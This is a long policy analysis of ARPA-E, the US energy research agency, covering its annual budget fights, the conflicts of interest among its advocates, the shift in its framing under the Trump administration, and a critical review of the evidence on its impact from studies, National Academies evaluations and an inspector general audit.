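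For the United States, doubling meant reaching $12.8 billion by 2021, according to Sivaram and colleagues, which implies a starting point of $6.4 billion. The target was lower than the council's $16 billion, but it came from a president rather than a lobby group. Gates had offered private money for the next stage of development, which scientists and think tanks could not offer. The weakness of the pledge was that only Congress could supply the public money.

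### Did the members stand to gain?

Several of the council's members had money in the industries they wanted the government to support. Gates had founded TerraPower, which was developing an advanced nuclear reactor. Doerr's firm, Kleiner Perkins, had invested heavily in clean energy startups, and General Electric sold wind turbines, gas turbines and nuclear equipment. The council gave a fourth-generation nuclear plant, the kind TerraPower was designing, as one example of what the New Energy Challenge Program might build. Congress never created that program, but in 2020 the Energy Department chose TerraPower for one of two large awards to demonstrate advanced reactors.

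The council's later members had interests of their own. In 2020 the council recommended strengthening the Energy Department's loan office. That office had already guaranteed billions of dollars in loans to a subsidiary of Southern Company, whose chief executive sat on the council, to build a nuclear plant in Georgia.

Defenders of the council can reply that its members' business connections were public knowledge, and that people with no stake in energy would have known less about why private investors avoid it. A larger research budget would also pay for work by the members' competitors, and ARPA-E chooses its projects by competition. Most importantly, the case for public research does not depend on the executives' word, because Howell's study of small grants and the estimates of spillovers came from researchers who were not selling energy technology.

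This reply is convincing for early research, where the benefits are spread widely and no member could expect much of the money. It is less convincing for demonstration plants and loans, because only a few companies can build a full-size reactor and some of them had a seat on the council. The independent evidence is also weakest for these later stages. Congress has good reason to want advice from someone else when executives ask for money to build plants their own companies might own. The council could have helped by publishing its members' relevant holdings next to each recommendation.

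## Defending the budget each year

The American Energy Innovation Council wanted $1 billion a year for ARPA-E. The agency has never received even half of that, and its supporters have had to win each budget separately. The table shows what each president requested and what Congress provided, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | President making the request | Request | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
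| 2009 | Bush | 0 | 415 |
| 2010 | Obama | 10 | 0 |
| 2011 | Obama | 300 | 180 |
| 2012 | Obama | 550 | 275 |
| 2013 | Obama | 350 | 251 |
| 2014 | Obama | 379 | 280 |
| 2015 | Obama | 325 | 280 |
| 2016 | Obama | 325 | 291 |
| 2017 | Obama | 350 | 306 |
| 2018 | Trump | 20 | 353 |
| 2019 | Trump | 0 | 366 |
| 2020 | Trump | −287 | 425 |
| 2021 | Trump | −311 | 427 |
| 2022 | Biden | 500 | 450 |
| 2023 | Biden | 700 | 470 |
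| 2024 | Biden | 650 | 460 |
| 2025 | Biden | 450 | 460 |
| 2026 | Trump | 200 | 350 |
| 2027 | Trump | 200 | not settled |

A negative request means the president wanted to cancel more unspent money than he would provide in new money. The figures for FY2012 and FY2017 exclude $100 million and $150 million, respectively, that President Obama hoped to get outside the annual budget process. The FY2013 budget is the amount left after automatic government-wide cuts.

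The stimulus money explains the first two rows. Congress then gave ARPA-E its first substantial regular budget in FY2011 and kept it between $250 million and $310 million for the next six years, whatever President Obama requested. The budget grew fastest while President Trump was trying to close the agency, rising 40 percent from FY2017 to FY2021. It then rose only 8 percent by FY2025, even though President Biden at one point requested $700 million. Prices rose about 20 percent over those four years, so ARPA-E could fund less research at the end of Biden's term than at the start.

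### The attempt to close the agency

In March 2017 Trump proposed eliminating ARPA-E, arguing that private companies were better placed to finance disruptive energy research. Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil had objected to the agency for much the same reason in 2005. Trump's full budget request in May included $20 million to wind the agency down.

The House agreed and put nothing for ARPA-E in its FY2018 bill. But Lamar Alexander, the Republican who had asked the National Academies for the study that led to ARPA-E, chaired the Senate's energy and water subcommittee. He and Dianne Feinstein, its senior Democrat, proposed $330 million. The final law gave the agency $353 million, more than either chamber had proposed.

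Alexander's support helps explain why the Senate held out. ARPA-E got more than he had proposed after a budget deal in February 2018 raised the legal cap on nondefense spending by $63 billion for that year. The higher cap let appropriators increase ARPA-E's budget without taking money from other programs, such as dams or laboratories. In each of the next three years, Trump asked Congress to close the agency, and Congress increased its budget instead.

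The administration also held back money Congress had already provided. In 2017 the Energy Department withheld $91 million from ARPA-E, equivalent to 30 percent of the agency's FY2017 budget, because of proposals in the president's FY2018 request.

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants Congress to cancel an appropriation must send it a special message identifying the money. He may then withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session, but must release it if Congress does not agree. In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office ruled that the Department of Energy had broken this law by withholding ARPA-E's money. The president had proposed the cancellation in his budget request, which did not count as a special message. The department had released the full amount by the time of the ruling.

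GAO can sue to have money released but cannot penalize the officials involved, so its ruling offered little protection against the next delay. ARPA-E's appropriation helps more because Congress makes the project money available "until expended", so officials cannot make it lapse by waiting for the fiscal year to end. But having no deadline also makes a long delay easier to excuse, and the next administration could try to cancel any unspent balance. Trump tried to cancel such balances in his budget requests for FY2020 and FY2021.

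### The Energy Act of 2020

In February 2020 Trump asked Congress to close ARPA-E. That December he signed the Energy Act of 2020, which authorized five years of rising budgets for the agency. Congress had attached the act to a large year-end spending law.

| Fiscal year | Authorized, $ million | Appropriated, $ million | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 435 | 427 | 98% |
| 2022 | 500 | 450 | 90% |
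| 2023 | 575 | 470 | 82% |
| 2024 | 675 | 460 | 68% |
| 2025 | 750 | 460 | 61% |
| Total | 2,935 | 2,267 | 77% |

In the first year, the authorized amount was close to what Congress was already spending. But appropriators still had to fit ARPA-E under their spending ceiling, and by the fifth year the gap between the authorized amount and existing spending was $290 million.

The act helped the agency more in other ways. It added nuclear waste and the reliability and security of energy infrastructure to ARPA-E's goals, which made the agency easier to defend under a president with little interest in the climate. It also ordered the National Academies' second review, which endorsed the agency, but only after the House Appropriations Committee had approved a lower budget for FY2027.

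The act set amounts for ARPA-E only through FY2025, so the agency's defenders can no longer cite a figure for the current year that Congress approved in the act. Congress can still fund ARPA-E, and the House bill for FY2027 cites the 2007 law as authority for the agency's work.

### The cut of 2026

In his first budget request after returning to office, Trump sought $200 million for ARPA-E in FY2026 rather than asking Congress to close it. The request would have reduced the agency's staff from 67 to 58, according to the Energy Department's budget justification. Congress now had to decide only how large ARPA-E should be. After four earlier requests for zero funding, it had to decide whether the agency should exist at all, and it kept the agency each time.

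The final law gave ARPA-E the House's figure, $64 million less than the Senate draft. But compared with the House figures that Holland & Knight listed, the energy efficiency and renewables office got $100 million more and the electricity office got $10 million more. The Office of Science kept its budget.

Noll, Ross and colleagues (2026) report that the bill had support from both parties, receiving 82 votes in the Senate, with ten Democrats and four Republicans against. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* presented it as a rejection of steep cuts sought by Trump and House Republicans. That was fair compared with the president's request, but not compared with the year before, because the bill cut ARPA-E's budget by $110 million. Trump's low request may have helped to make that cut look like a successful defense of the budget.

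He requested $200.3 million for FY2027. House Appropriations Committee Democrats objected that the House's $300 million would cut the agency by another $50 million. The Senate took longer because its top appropriators disagreed about spending levels and policy conditions. Mitch McConnell's long absence through illness also delayed the committee, Picon reported in July.

Irene Ngun's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation) found that the bills the committee finally released kept most nondefense research accounts close to their FY2026 levels, which would mean about $350 million for ARPA-E. In early December 2026, Congress had still not settled the budget, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

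### Canceled awards

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that it was ending 321 awards worth $7.56 billion from six offices, including ARPA-E. The awards averaged about $24 million, nearly ten times as much as a typical ARPA-E grant, so most of the money probably came from the other offices.

Even so, researchers considering an ARPA-E grant had reason to worry that the department would not honor it. In *Key Takeaways from the U.S. Department of Energy's FY 2027 Budget Hearings* (2026), the lawyers Ross, McDonald and colleagues describe "a long period of uncertainty" for many of the department's grantees. They thought the hearings in April 2026 had resolved it.

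Congress has responded mostly by asking for information. Under the House bill for FY2027, the department would have to tell the appropriations committees at least three business days before it ended an award of $1 million or more, which would cover most ARPA-E grants. Members would have time to appeal to the energy secretary on behalf of a company in their state or district, but the committees could not block the cancellation. The Senate bills also contain new reporting requirements, including some on spending plans, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation.

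### How supporters make their case

Much of the annual defense of ARPA-E is done through short documents for congressional staff. In June 2025 the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), whose members include universities and scientific societies, urged Congress to reject the 57 percent cut and provide $500 million. The coalition mainly campaigns for the Office of Science, and the scientists who testified in 2006 had feared that ARPA-E would take money from that office. The coalition's defense of ARPA-E shows how far the office's supporters had come to accept the agency.

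In its headline for the statement, the Association of American Universities urged Congress to "maintain" $500 million, an amount ARPA-E had never received. Advocates often ask for more than the current budget to leave room for compromise. The higher request made little visible difference here, because the final figure was $350 million.

The coalition also gave Congress local examples, including a storage system in Texas and a sodium-ion battery factory in Michigan. Members who don't care about energy research may still care about a factory in their state. But the companies behind these examples can fail. Natron Energy, which owned the Michigan factory, shut down in September 2025, three months after the coalition had praised it.

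The Association of American Universities' two-page fact sheet, *ARPA-E* (2026), names six companies, but not Natron. For most of the six, it also names a university connected with the founders or the research, such as Georgia Tech for the battery company Sila and the University of Minnesota for Niron Magnetics. These connections give members of Congress from Georgia and Minnesota a reason to support the agency, and give each university an example to cite when its president visits Washington.

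The fact sheet also lists 173 companies and $15.2 billion of private investment, but doesn't address how much of that ARPA-E caused. Its opening argument is the race with China, where public spending on energy research has grown by an average of 12 percent a year since 2009. The fact sheet seems to reuse some older text, since the March 2026 version still says that Sila expects to begin production at its battery plant in 2025. Staff who notice the mistake may trust the other claims less.

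These documents are cheap to produce and help friendly members answer questions, but there is little evidence that they change votes. Supporters made similar arguments in 2017, when the House proposed no funding for ARPA-E. The Senate's resistance owed more to Alexander, who controlled the first draft of its bill and had supported the idea of the agency before it was created. Members of both parties have continued to fund ARPA-E since he retired in January 2021, but in the FY2026 negotiations nobody secured any of the extra money the Senate draft had proposed.

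### New words for a new administration

Defenders also changed how they described the agency. The Energy Sciences Coalition argued that ARPA-E would help "ensure U.S. energy dominance", using the administration's slogan. Neither its statement nor the universities' fact sheet mentions climate change.

The Energy Department changed its language in the same way. In its FY2027 budget justification, it promises that ARPA-E will focus on "reliable, firm power", electricity available whatever the weather. Reducing emissions is still one of the agency's legal goals, but the department does not mention it.

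Much of this relabeling is honest, because the same technology can serve several purposes. ARPA-E funded Niron in 2012 to make magnets for electric cars and wind turbines without rare earths. The universities can now present the company as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals. The coalition describes a methane detector as a tool to help oil and gas companies find leaks, though it also helps reduce emissions of a powerful greenhouse gas.

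The agency's work on minerals and fusion also predates 2025. It opened a program on alternatives to rare earths in 2011 and one on fusion in 2014. The change since 2025 has been in emphasis. In August 2025, for example, the department included ARPA-E's work on recovering metals from industrial wastewater in a package of critical minerals measures.

Some of the change may be only in how the department classifies the work. It classed half of ARPA-E's FY2024 budget as development and half as applied research. For FY2025, with the same total, it classed three-quarters as applied research. The new split fits the view that companies should pay for later-stage work, but ARPA-E still plans to fund such work through SCALEUP.

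It is hard to tell how much money the new language has saved. The administration had already adopted it when requesting $200 million for ARPA-E for FY2026, and a year later it requested almost exactly the same amount. Yet the administration was interested in firm power. For FY2027 it wanted to move $3.5 billion from the infrastructure law into a new account for coal, gas, nuclear and other plants that run around the clock, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the language persuaded anyone, it was probably Republicans in Congress who wanted to keep ARPA-E and needed a reason their party would accept.

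Programs that could not be described this way did worse. The administration requested nothing for wind, solar and hydrogen research in FY2027, and the House committee agreed. ARPA-E's budget, by contrast, has no separate solar line for opponents to cut.

The drawback is that ARPA-E may stop funding the research that most needs its money. If Congress ends the Department of Energy's wind, solar and hydrogen research, more promising work in those fields will have no other funder, and ARPA-E has promised to concentrate on firm power. A program director who wants to start a wind program would need approval from the agency's head, who answers to the energy secretary. With at most two new focused programs planned for FY2027, the department could steer all of them without canceling any grants.

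Better batteries and heat storage can still qualify as firm power, because they make wind and solar power available when people need it. A cheaper solar cell is harder to defend as firm power, so its inventor's best chance of funding may be the OPEN call planned for 2027, which accepts ideas from any field of energy. The projects ARPA-E chooses in that call will be better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its budget request.

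## Judging whether ARPA-E works

Supporters of ARPA-E usually begin by citing large numbers. By March 2026, according to the university association AAU, the agency had put $4.21 billion into more than 1,700 projects. The project teams had formed 173 companies, obtained 1,240 patents and raised nearly $15.2 billion from private investors. These figures don't show how much of this would have happened without ARPA-E.

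### What the totals count

The first two figures show how much ARPA-E spent and how widely it spread the money. The others count outcomes that followed a grant, whether or not the grant caused them. Without ARPA-E, some founders would have started their companies with other money, and some inventors would have filed the same patents a little later.

The private investment figure is the easiest to misread. It comes to $3.60 for every dollar from ARPA-E, which AAU describes as "more than tripling" the public money. But if investors would have supplied three-quarters of it anyway, each public dollar attracted only 90 cents of additional investment. By mid-2025, nearly all of the private money had gone to 258 projects, about 15 percent of the total.

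The Department of Energy (2025) told Congress that ARPA-E's projects are too early for private support. If that were true of every project, the agency could take credit for most of the later investment. But the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that too many early grants went to companies that already had private money for similar technologies, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump’s plan to scrap key climate change research institute*.

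Heritage was partly right about the companies. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues found in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* that 56 percent of the startups ARPA-E funded in 2010 had already raised venture capital. But investors who back a company may still refuse to fund its riskiest project. Goldstein and colleagues quote investment firms that told government auditors they "generally do not fund projects that rely on unproven technologies". One public company said its management wanted a return of at least 20 percent a year.

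The totals also differ between sources. The table below draws on fact sheets from ARPA-E (2024) and AAU (2025), the March 2026 fact sheet, and figures Grist took from the National Academies' 2026 evaluation.

| Date | Source | Companies formed | Patents | Later investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | ARPA-E | 150 | 1,073 | $11.8 billion, private |
| May 2025 | AAU | 167 | 1,225 | nearly $15 billion, private |
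| March 2026 | AAU | 173 | 1,240 | nearly $15.2 billion, private |
| August 2026 | Grist | not given | over 1,400 | over $20 billion, "additional funding" |

The first three rows differ because they are snapshots from different dates. The patent count in the last row is probably higher because the National Academies counted patents differently. The count rose by only 15 in the ten months to March 2026, so it is unlikely to have risen by another 160 in the next five months.

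Hiar reports that private equity investors invested $15.2 billion, and attributes that figure to the same evaluation. The $20 billion presumably also includes other kinds of money, such as later government grants, so campaigners should not call it private investment.

### Twenty-five startups from 2010

To estimate ARPA-E's effect, researchers need companies that resemble the ones it funded. Goldstein and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2020, assembled data on 1,287 US clean technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. They sorted them into four groups:

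- 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010
- startups that ARPA-E turned down that year but publicly "encouraged"
- startups that won 2010 awards from the Energy Department's renewables and efficiency office
- all the other startups, some of which had other federal support

Of the 25 ARPA-E startups, 80 percent filed at least one successful patent application from 2011 to 2014, a higher share than in any other group. But they had begun with an advantage, since more than half had filed for a patent before 2010. Their mix of fields was also different, with nine of the 25 (36 percent) developing energy storage, compared with 6 percent of all the startups.

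To deal with this, the researchers adjusted statistically for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. They also repeated the analysis on 238 companies matched on the same characteristics, including 23 of the 25 that ARPA-E had funded.

In the matched comparison, ARPA-E startups filed patents at 2.2 times the rate of similar companies. The statistical model uses the logarithm of the patenting rate, and its coefficient for an ARPA-E award is 0.793, so the ratio is *e*^0.793, or about 2.2. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.196, which gives the ratio a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.2. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

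When the researchers adjusted only for age and field, the coefficient was 1.393, equivalent to four times the rate. On the logarithmic scale, half of this apparent advantage came from what the companies had done before ARPA-E chose them.

The business results were much less clear. The same conversion, applied to the coefficients for matched companies, gives these comparisons with other clean technology startups:

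| Outcome | ARPA-E startups compared with others | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | 2.2 times the rate | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | 1.9 times the rate | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| Sold or listed on the stock market | 0.7 times the odds | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Still operating in 2019, or sold or listed | 1.4 times the odds | 0.4 to 4.8 |

Goldstein and colleagues found that ARPA-E startups had no detectable advantage in any of the three business outcomes, but the agency may still have had an effect. The central estimate for venture capital is almost as large as the one for patents, but the data are compatible with anything from 30 percent less money to five times as much. In the full set of 1,287 companies, the estimate showed almost no difference. The researchers called their result tentative and hoped someone would repeat the study with more companies.

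Uncertainty shrinks approximately with the square root of the number of companies. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 55 funded startups for an estimate of 1.9 to be statistically significant, and about twice that many to detect an effect of that size reliably. ARPA-E has probably funded enough startups since 2010 for such a study.

### Why rejected applicants are a flattering comparison

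ARPA-E looks far better when its winners are compared with the applicants it rejected. Among startups matched for earlier patents and funding, rejected applicants raised venture capital at about one-tenth the rate of other clean technology startups. ARPA-E's winners raised it at 1.9 times the rate of those other startups, which is not a clear difference. Together, these ratios imply that winners raised venture capital at roughly 18 times the rate of rejected applicants.

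Companies that win grants may do better than rejected applicants because the grants helped them, which economists call a treatment effect, or because the agency picked companies that were already likely to succeed, a selection effect. Suppose 100 companies apply and only 20 would raise private money without a grant. If the agency funds exactly those 20 and its grants change nothing, every funded company will raise private money and no rejected applicant will. Comparing the two groups would make the agency look very effective, even though its grants were wasted.

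Goldstein and colleagues doubt that selection fully explains the results. They compared funded applicants only with others the agency had encouraged, who should have been among the better ones, and adjusted for earlier success. ARPA-E also says it prefers risky ideas to safe ones.

The companies ARPA-E rejected looked weaker at the start than the winners. Only 18 percent had raised private money before 2010, compared with 56 percent of the winners. The rejected companies had also agreed to appear on a public list meant to help them find partners. A company with plenty of willing investors had less reason to do that, so the list may have left out some of the strongest rejected companies.

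Another explanation favors ARPA-E. The companies that apply to it may have unusually difficult technologies that need a lot of money and time. They would normally do worse than other startups, and the grants may have raised the winners to the average. If so, rejected applicants are the right comparison, and comparing the winners with ordinary startups makes the agency look worse than it is. The data can't rule out either explanation.

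Startups funded by the renewables office patented no faster than other companies, so public money alone is unlikely to explain ARPA-E's advantage in patents. The explanation could be the close attention of program directors, their ability to pick inventive companies, or simply their habit of encouraging teams to file.

ARPA-E's effect is harder to measure because its program directors do not follow a ranking when they choose projects, so researchers cannot compare companies on either side of a funding cutoff, as Howell did. The agency could create a fair comparison by choosing at random among borderline proposals. Directors would give up discretion only over proposals they could barely tell apart, and within several years Congress would have much better evidence about what the grants do.

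### Objections from people who had worked at ARPA-E

In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020), former officials disputed the 2020 study's data and purpose. The agency complained that the researchers had left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as QuantumScape, a battery company that was based on work at Stanford and was about to go public at a valuation of $3.3 billion.

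David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, said he had found another $230 million of venture capital raised by the funded startups. Adding that to the money raised by QuantumScape and four other spinoffs would nearly double the $984 million in the study. Danielson by then worked for Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which had invested in ten ARPA-E startups, including QuantumScape.

Goldstein replied that she had included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, to compare like with like. This is a good defense of the method, because adding successful spinoffs to one side of the comparison without looking for equally successful university spinoffs on the other would bias the result in ARPA-E's favor. But university teams were an important part of ARPA-E's portfolio, and the study leaves out their spinoffs.

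Danielson's other corrections were less helpful to the agency. He counted more failures among the startups than the researchers had, and said that the sale of a startup is more often a sign of failure than of success, because founders who give up can usually sell their technology cheaply. If so, the study's figures on sales and stock market listings are weak evidence for or against the agency.

Arun Majumdar, the first head of ARPA-E, objected to the test itself. He told Physics Today that the agency was never meant to bridge the valley of death and that its job was research, not creating businesses. This is hard to accept, because ARPA-E described that gap in its first call for proposals and advertises how much private money its teams raise. Since it presents follow-on funding as proof of success, it should expect researchers to check that funding. Majumdar was more convincing when he said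 that ARPA-E cannot create customers, and that this would take a carbon tax, regulation or government purchasing.

### The first National Academies evaluation

The National Academies published their first evaluation in 2017, when ARPA-E had completed only a little over 200 projects. Congress had ordered the study, and the National Academies received money for it from the Energy Department and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The committee interviewed people, observed meetings, studied particular projects and hired Goldstein to compare ARPA-E's awards with those of two other offices in the department:

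| Result | ARPA-E | Office of Science | Renewables and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

After adjustment for the size and length of awards, ARPA-E teams published at the same rate as Office of Science teams and still led the renewables office in both papers and patents. This is encouraging because it suggests that ARPA-E's projects were practical enough to patent without being scientifically weak. But the Office of Science funds basic research, which seldom leads directly to a patent, so producing more patents than it does is not a great achievement.

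These figures were also soon out of date. Dividing $4.21 billion by the 1,240 patents reported in March 2026 gives $3.4 million per patent, less than half the 2017 figure. Projects had taken four years on average to produce a patent, and many had not run long enough by 2017, so the drop does not necessarily mean that ARPA-E became more efficient. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank that supports the agency, reported averages of 0.52 patents and 2.42 papers per project and called ARPA-E "a winning model". Such averages are useful for comparing offices, but they give a trivial invention the same weight as a lasting one.

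Augustine, whose committee had proposed ARPA-E, told Physics Today that he gave patents little weight because researchers sometimes file four or five when one would be enough, to impress a funder, while some large companies avoid patents to keep their plans secret. He preferred to count new companies and industry's investment, though those figures have the problems described above.

The committee reviewed 63 projects in electricity storage, ARPA-E's largest field. The agency had canceled five, 28 were complete and 30 were still running. Twenty had received follow-on funding from public or private sources. By the end of 2016, four companies had a mass-produced product on the market, but the committee could not be sure that ARPA-E had paid to develop those products. Most of the companies with something to sell had existed before their grant and already had a clear technical plan.

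Even a simple measure of success, the share of projects that received follow-on funding, depends on what counts as follow-on funding. The National Academies put the share at a quarter in one part of their evaluation and at 9.5 percent in another. The lower figure matches the 45 projects, out of 475, for which ARPA-E had announced private investment. The higher one probably includes money from other parts of government.

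The committee concluded that ARPA-E was "not failing and is not in need of reform". This is weaker praise than it sounds, because the members explained that such an early evaluation could reach a firm verdict only in extreme cases, such as an agency doing extremely badly. They found little evidence that ARPA-E had transformed any industry yet, and they had not expected to, because energy technologies often take decades to mature.

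They did ask ARPA-E to build a system linking its projects' results to the goals set for it in law, and to follow its teams for at least ten years after their funding ended. They urged the agency to start at once, because delay would make the task harder.

### The second evaluation

Congress had allowed the second committee to recommend closing the agency, but the committee instead called for reliable funding. According to Lowry, it reported in August 2026 that companies with an ARPA-E award later received more patents and investment than companies that had applied unsuccessfully.

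The finding agrees with the 2020 study, but it relies on the comparison most favorable to the agency. ARPA-E could produce the same gap just by choosing companies that would have done well without its funding. The result would be more persuasive if the winners had also done better than similar companies that never applied.

Grist reports that the committee found around 40 percent of ARPA-E's grants led to "crowding in". The committee seems to have meant that once one company shows a technology is feasible, others enter the field and try to copy it. Economists usually use the term more broadly, for any private spending that public money draws in.

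If other companies copied ARPA-E projects, that would be an important benefit, since this kind of spillover justifies public research. Comparing funded companies with ordinary startups would then understate what ARPA-E achieves, because the other startups' results would improve too and the difference would shrink.

It is hard to know what those competitors would have done without ARPA-E's grants. Program directors look for fields that are about to open up, so new companies might have entered many of them anyway. If companies enter 35 percent of comparable fields that receive no grants, then ARPA-E made the difference in only 5 percent of the fields it funded, not 40 percent. The finding is a good reason to study these fields more closely, but it is not yet an estimate of how much activity the agency caused.

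ARPA-E (2026) credits its ALPHA program, which began in 2014, with helping to build an American fusion industry. It cites companies such as Zap Energy and Realta Fusion, and more than $1.5 billion in private investment. The claim is plausible because the program started when few funders wanted unconventional and cheaper approaches to fusion. Testing it would require estimating how many of these companies investors would have backed without the program.

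The committee wanted to triple SCALEUP's budget to $120 million a year because, as Lowry reports, energy companies have few other sources of money while they are commercializing a technology. The 2020 study gives some support to this idea, since the startups it examined were inventive but had no clear advantage in the market. But public grants may not produce successful companies even where money is short. Howell found that the larger second-stage grants in another program had almost no measurable effect. As a condition of tripling SCALEUP's budget, Congress could reasonably ask ARPA-E to track both the companies that win awards and those that narrowly miss them.

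#### Who paid, and who sat on the committee

ARPA-E paid for the second evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two members had conflicts of interest. Héctor Abruña was a senior technical partner in a firm that invests in early clean energy companies, some of which had ARPA-E grants. His laboratory had also produced three startups in fields that ARPA-E funds. Karma Sawyer, who had once worked at ARPA-E, managed people at a national laboratory who were receiving ARPA-E funding.

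The National Academies explained that they needed members with this experience and could find nobody equally qualified without a conflict. This is believable because most people who understand ARPA-E have worked for it, received its funding or invested in its companies. The committee had more than a dozen members, and there is no sign that these two steered it.

The National Academies chose Abruña partly for his insight into SCALEUP, and investors in young energy companies would be among the first to gain if Congress tripled that program. His conflict of interest matters more for the recommendation to triple SCALEUP than for the patent comparison, which other researchers could check.

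The committee also heard from insiders. It spent an hour of its fifth information-gathering session with one recent program director, according to the agenda in the National Academies' *Evaluation of ARPA-E's Mission and Goals* (2025). Such testimony helps explain how the agency runs but is weak evidence of what it achieves.

According to Lowry, the committee asked ARPA-E to better measure the wider effects of its funding and to publish what it learns from projects that miss their milestones. The first committee had asked for much the same nine years earlier.

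### Unchecked records and a newer study

A June 2026 audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General showed that some of the data for such measurement are unreliable. ARPA-E requires companies that own inventions from its projects to report for at least ten years on how they use them, including where they manufacture them. The auditors found that nobody at the agency had checked these reports for accuracy. Among 20 awards with 62 inventions, two awards had no reports for a total of three inventions, and two other awards had gaps in the reports for another three.

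The auditors also found no evidence of site visits for nine of the 20 awards, although ARPA-E's policy calls for about two visits a year. Officials confirmed that seven had received no visits, mostly blaming the pandemic and a government shutdown. They said they had visited the other two but could not produce records.

The auditors picked the 20 awards by judgment, so the rates may not hold for the whole agency. They were checking whether companies manufacture in the United States, not whether the projects succeeded, and they found no hidden inventions. But evaluators would start with the same reports to learn whether an invention reached the market. ARPA-E agreed to document its visits and said it had begun to confirm that the products in the reports exist.

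Newer research has found a clearer effect on scientists than any study has shown for companies. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compares scientists who won grants from the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who did not. It uses the text of their publications to measure how close each scientist's work was to the grant's topic. After the award, the winners' research moved closer to the topic than the comparison group's did, and the shift was largest for ARPA-E grants.

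This supports ARPA-E's claim that it brings new people into energy research. The first committee thought it was too early to tell whether the agency was creating lasting research communities, and had seen none form without a program director's help. Some of the shift is almost automatic, since people paid to study a subject will publish on it. Comparing funders is more informative, because they all pay for research, yet general calls from the National Science Foundation shifted scientists' research less. This evidence doesn't show whether the new work is better than what those scientists would otherwise have done.

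### What four companies owe to their grants

Individual cases can show what a grant changed, but not the average effect of grants. ARPA-E changed the technology at 1366 Technologies, which makes silicon wafers for solar panels by casting them directly from molten silicon instead of sawing them from a crystal. The company had venture capital before ARPA-E gave it $4 million between 2010 and 2012, and it raised more than $50 million afterwards.

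The National Academies found that the grant paid for basic research that led to a new process, which replaced the one investors had been backing. ARPA-E can fairly claim credit for that change, but not for the whole $50 million, because investors were already interested in the company.

In 2013, before there was any company, ARPA-E began a $2.75 million grant to Harvard researchers who had copied the slippery surface of the insect-trapping pitcher plant. ARPA-E staff pressed them to look for a practical use, and after six months they settled on coatings that help refrigerator coils shed frost. In October 2014, the venture arm of the chemical company BASF led a $3 million investment in a startup, SLIPS Technologies. This sequence makes it easier to believe that ARPA-E made a difference, though the team might have found a use for the material in time. The 2020 study would have missed a company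 like this one, which did not exist when the grant began.

Fervo Energy, which produces electricity from underground heat, is now one of ARPA-E's most prominent successes. It went public in 2026 after several successful demonstrations and is signing agreements to power Google's data centers in Nevada. Grist dates Fervo's ARPA-E support to 2019, while AAU gives 2021, perhaps because they are counting different awards. Stanford University and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had helped the company earlier.

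ARPA-E deserves credit for backing Fervo before the current demand for constant clean power, but several other things contributed to Fervo's stock market debut. EFI Foundation's *Fervo and X-Energy* (2026) attributes that debut, and the listing of the nuclear company X-energy, to federal support in general. It also notes that both companies listed during a global oil shortage, when energy costs were rising. Investors wanted the kind of power Fervo sells. ARPA-E can fairly claim that its grant helped Fervo be ready at the right time.

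Natron, the sodium battery company that closed in 2025, received much more money but did less well. In 2020 ARPA-E gave it $19.9 million, about eight times the average grant, as one of the first SCALEUP awards. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina but could not find investors. Grist blames the drop in private interest in electric vehicles after President Trump's reelection. That may be part of the explanation, but a young company with a new battery can fail for many other reasons.

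Natron's failure shows that follow-on funding can be a poor measure of an award's success. Any private money the company raised after its grant presumably remains in ARPA-E's cumulative total, even though the company no longer exists. The failure does not prove that the award was a mistake, since an agency that takes risks will back some companies that fail. Natron's engineers may also take what they learned to other jobs, which would be a real benefit, though no one is measuring it.

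### Emissions, energy costs and the return to the public

There is almost no direct evidence of progress towards ARPA-E's legal goals, such as lower emissions. The first committee wanted to measure social and environmental effects but found too few products on the market to do so. Augustine told Physics Today that the ideal measure would be the tons of carbon kept out of the atmosphere, but that this was "probably impossible to figure". There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the emissions ARPA-E has prevented.

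ARPA-E's effect on energy costs is also hard to judge. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, two of the agency's early priorities, have become far cheaper since 2009, but Grist credits China's huge investment in factories. ARPA-E's research may have helped, but nobody has separated its effect from other causes. The second committee advised the agency to leave these fields and work on harder problems, such as fusion, storing power from one season to the next, and making steel and cement without carbon emissions. Results from that work will take even longer to appear.

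Danielson gave Physics Today a rough estimate of ARPA-E's financial return. Three companies the agency had supported, QuantumScape, Sila and Ginkgo Bioworks, were together worth about $8.5 billion in 2020, about two and a half times the agency's total spending. He called this loosely equivalent to a return of 19 percent a year for taxpayers. But taxpayers did not own the companies, and the estimate attributes the full $8.5 billion to ARPA-E, including the part that private investors paid for. The valuations also depended on what investors expected of companies that had yet to prove themselves.

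A few projects will probably account for most of whatever ARPA-E achieves, so averages from small samples are a poor guide. A study of 25 startups could easily miss the one company that justifies the whole program, or include it and make the typical grant look much better than it is.

ARPA-E's projects would roughly cover their cost if they kept the annual damage from US energy emissions 0.2 percent lower for ten years, before discounting and the further expense of building the technologies. Hausman puts that damage at $1 trillion a year, and ARPA-E's $4.21 billion is less than half a percent of that. The $15.2 billion in private money that followed is also a cost to society, since investors could have used it for something else. Including it raises the total to $19.4 billion, or about 2 percent of one year's damage.

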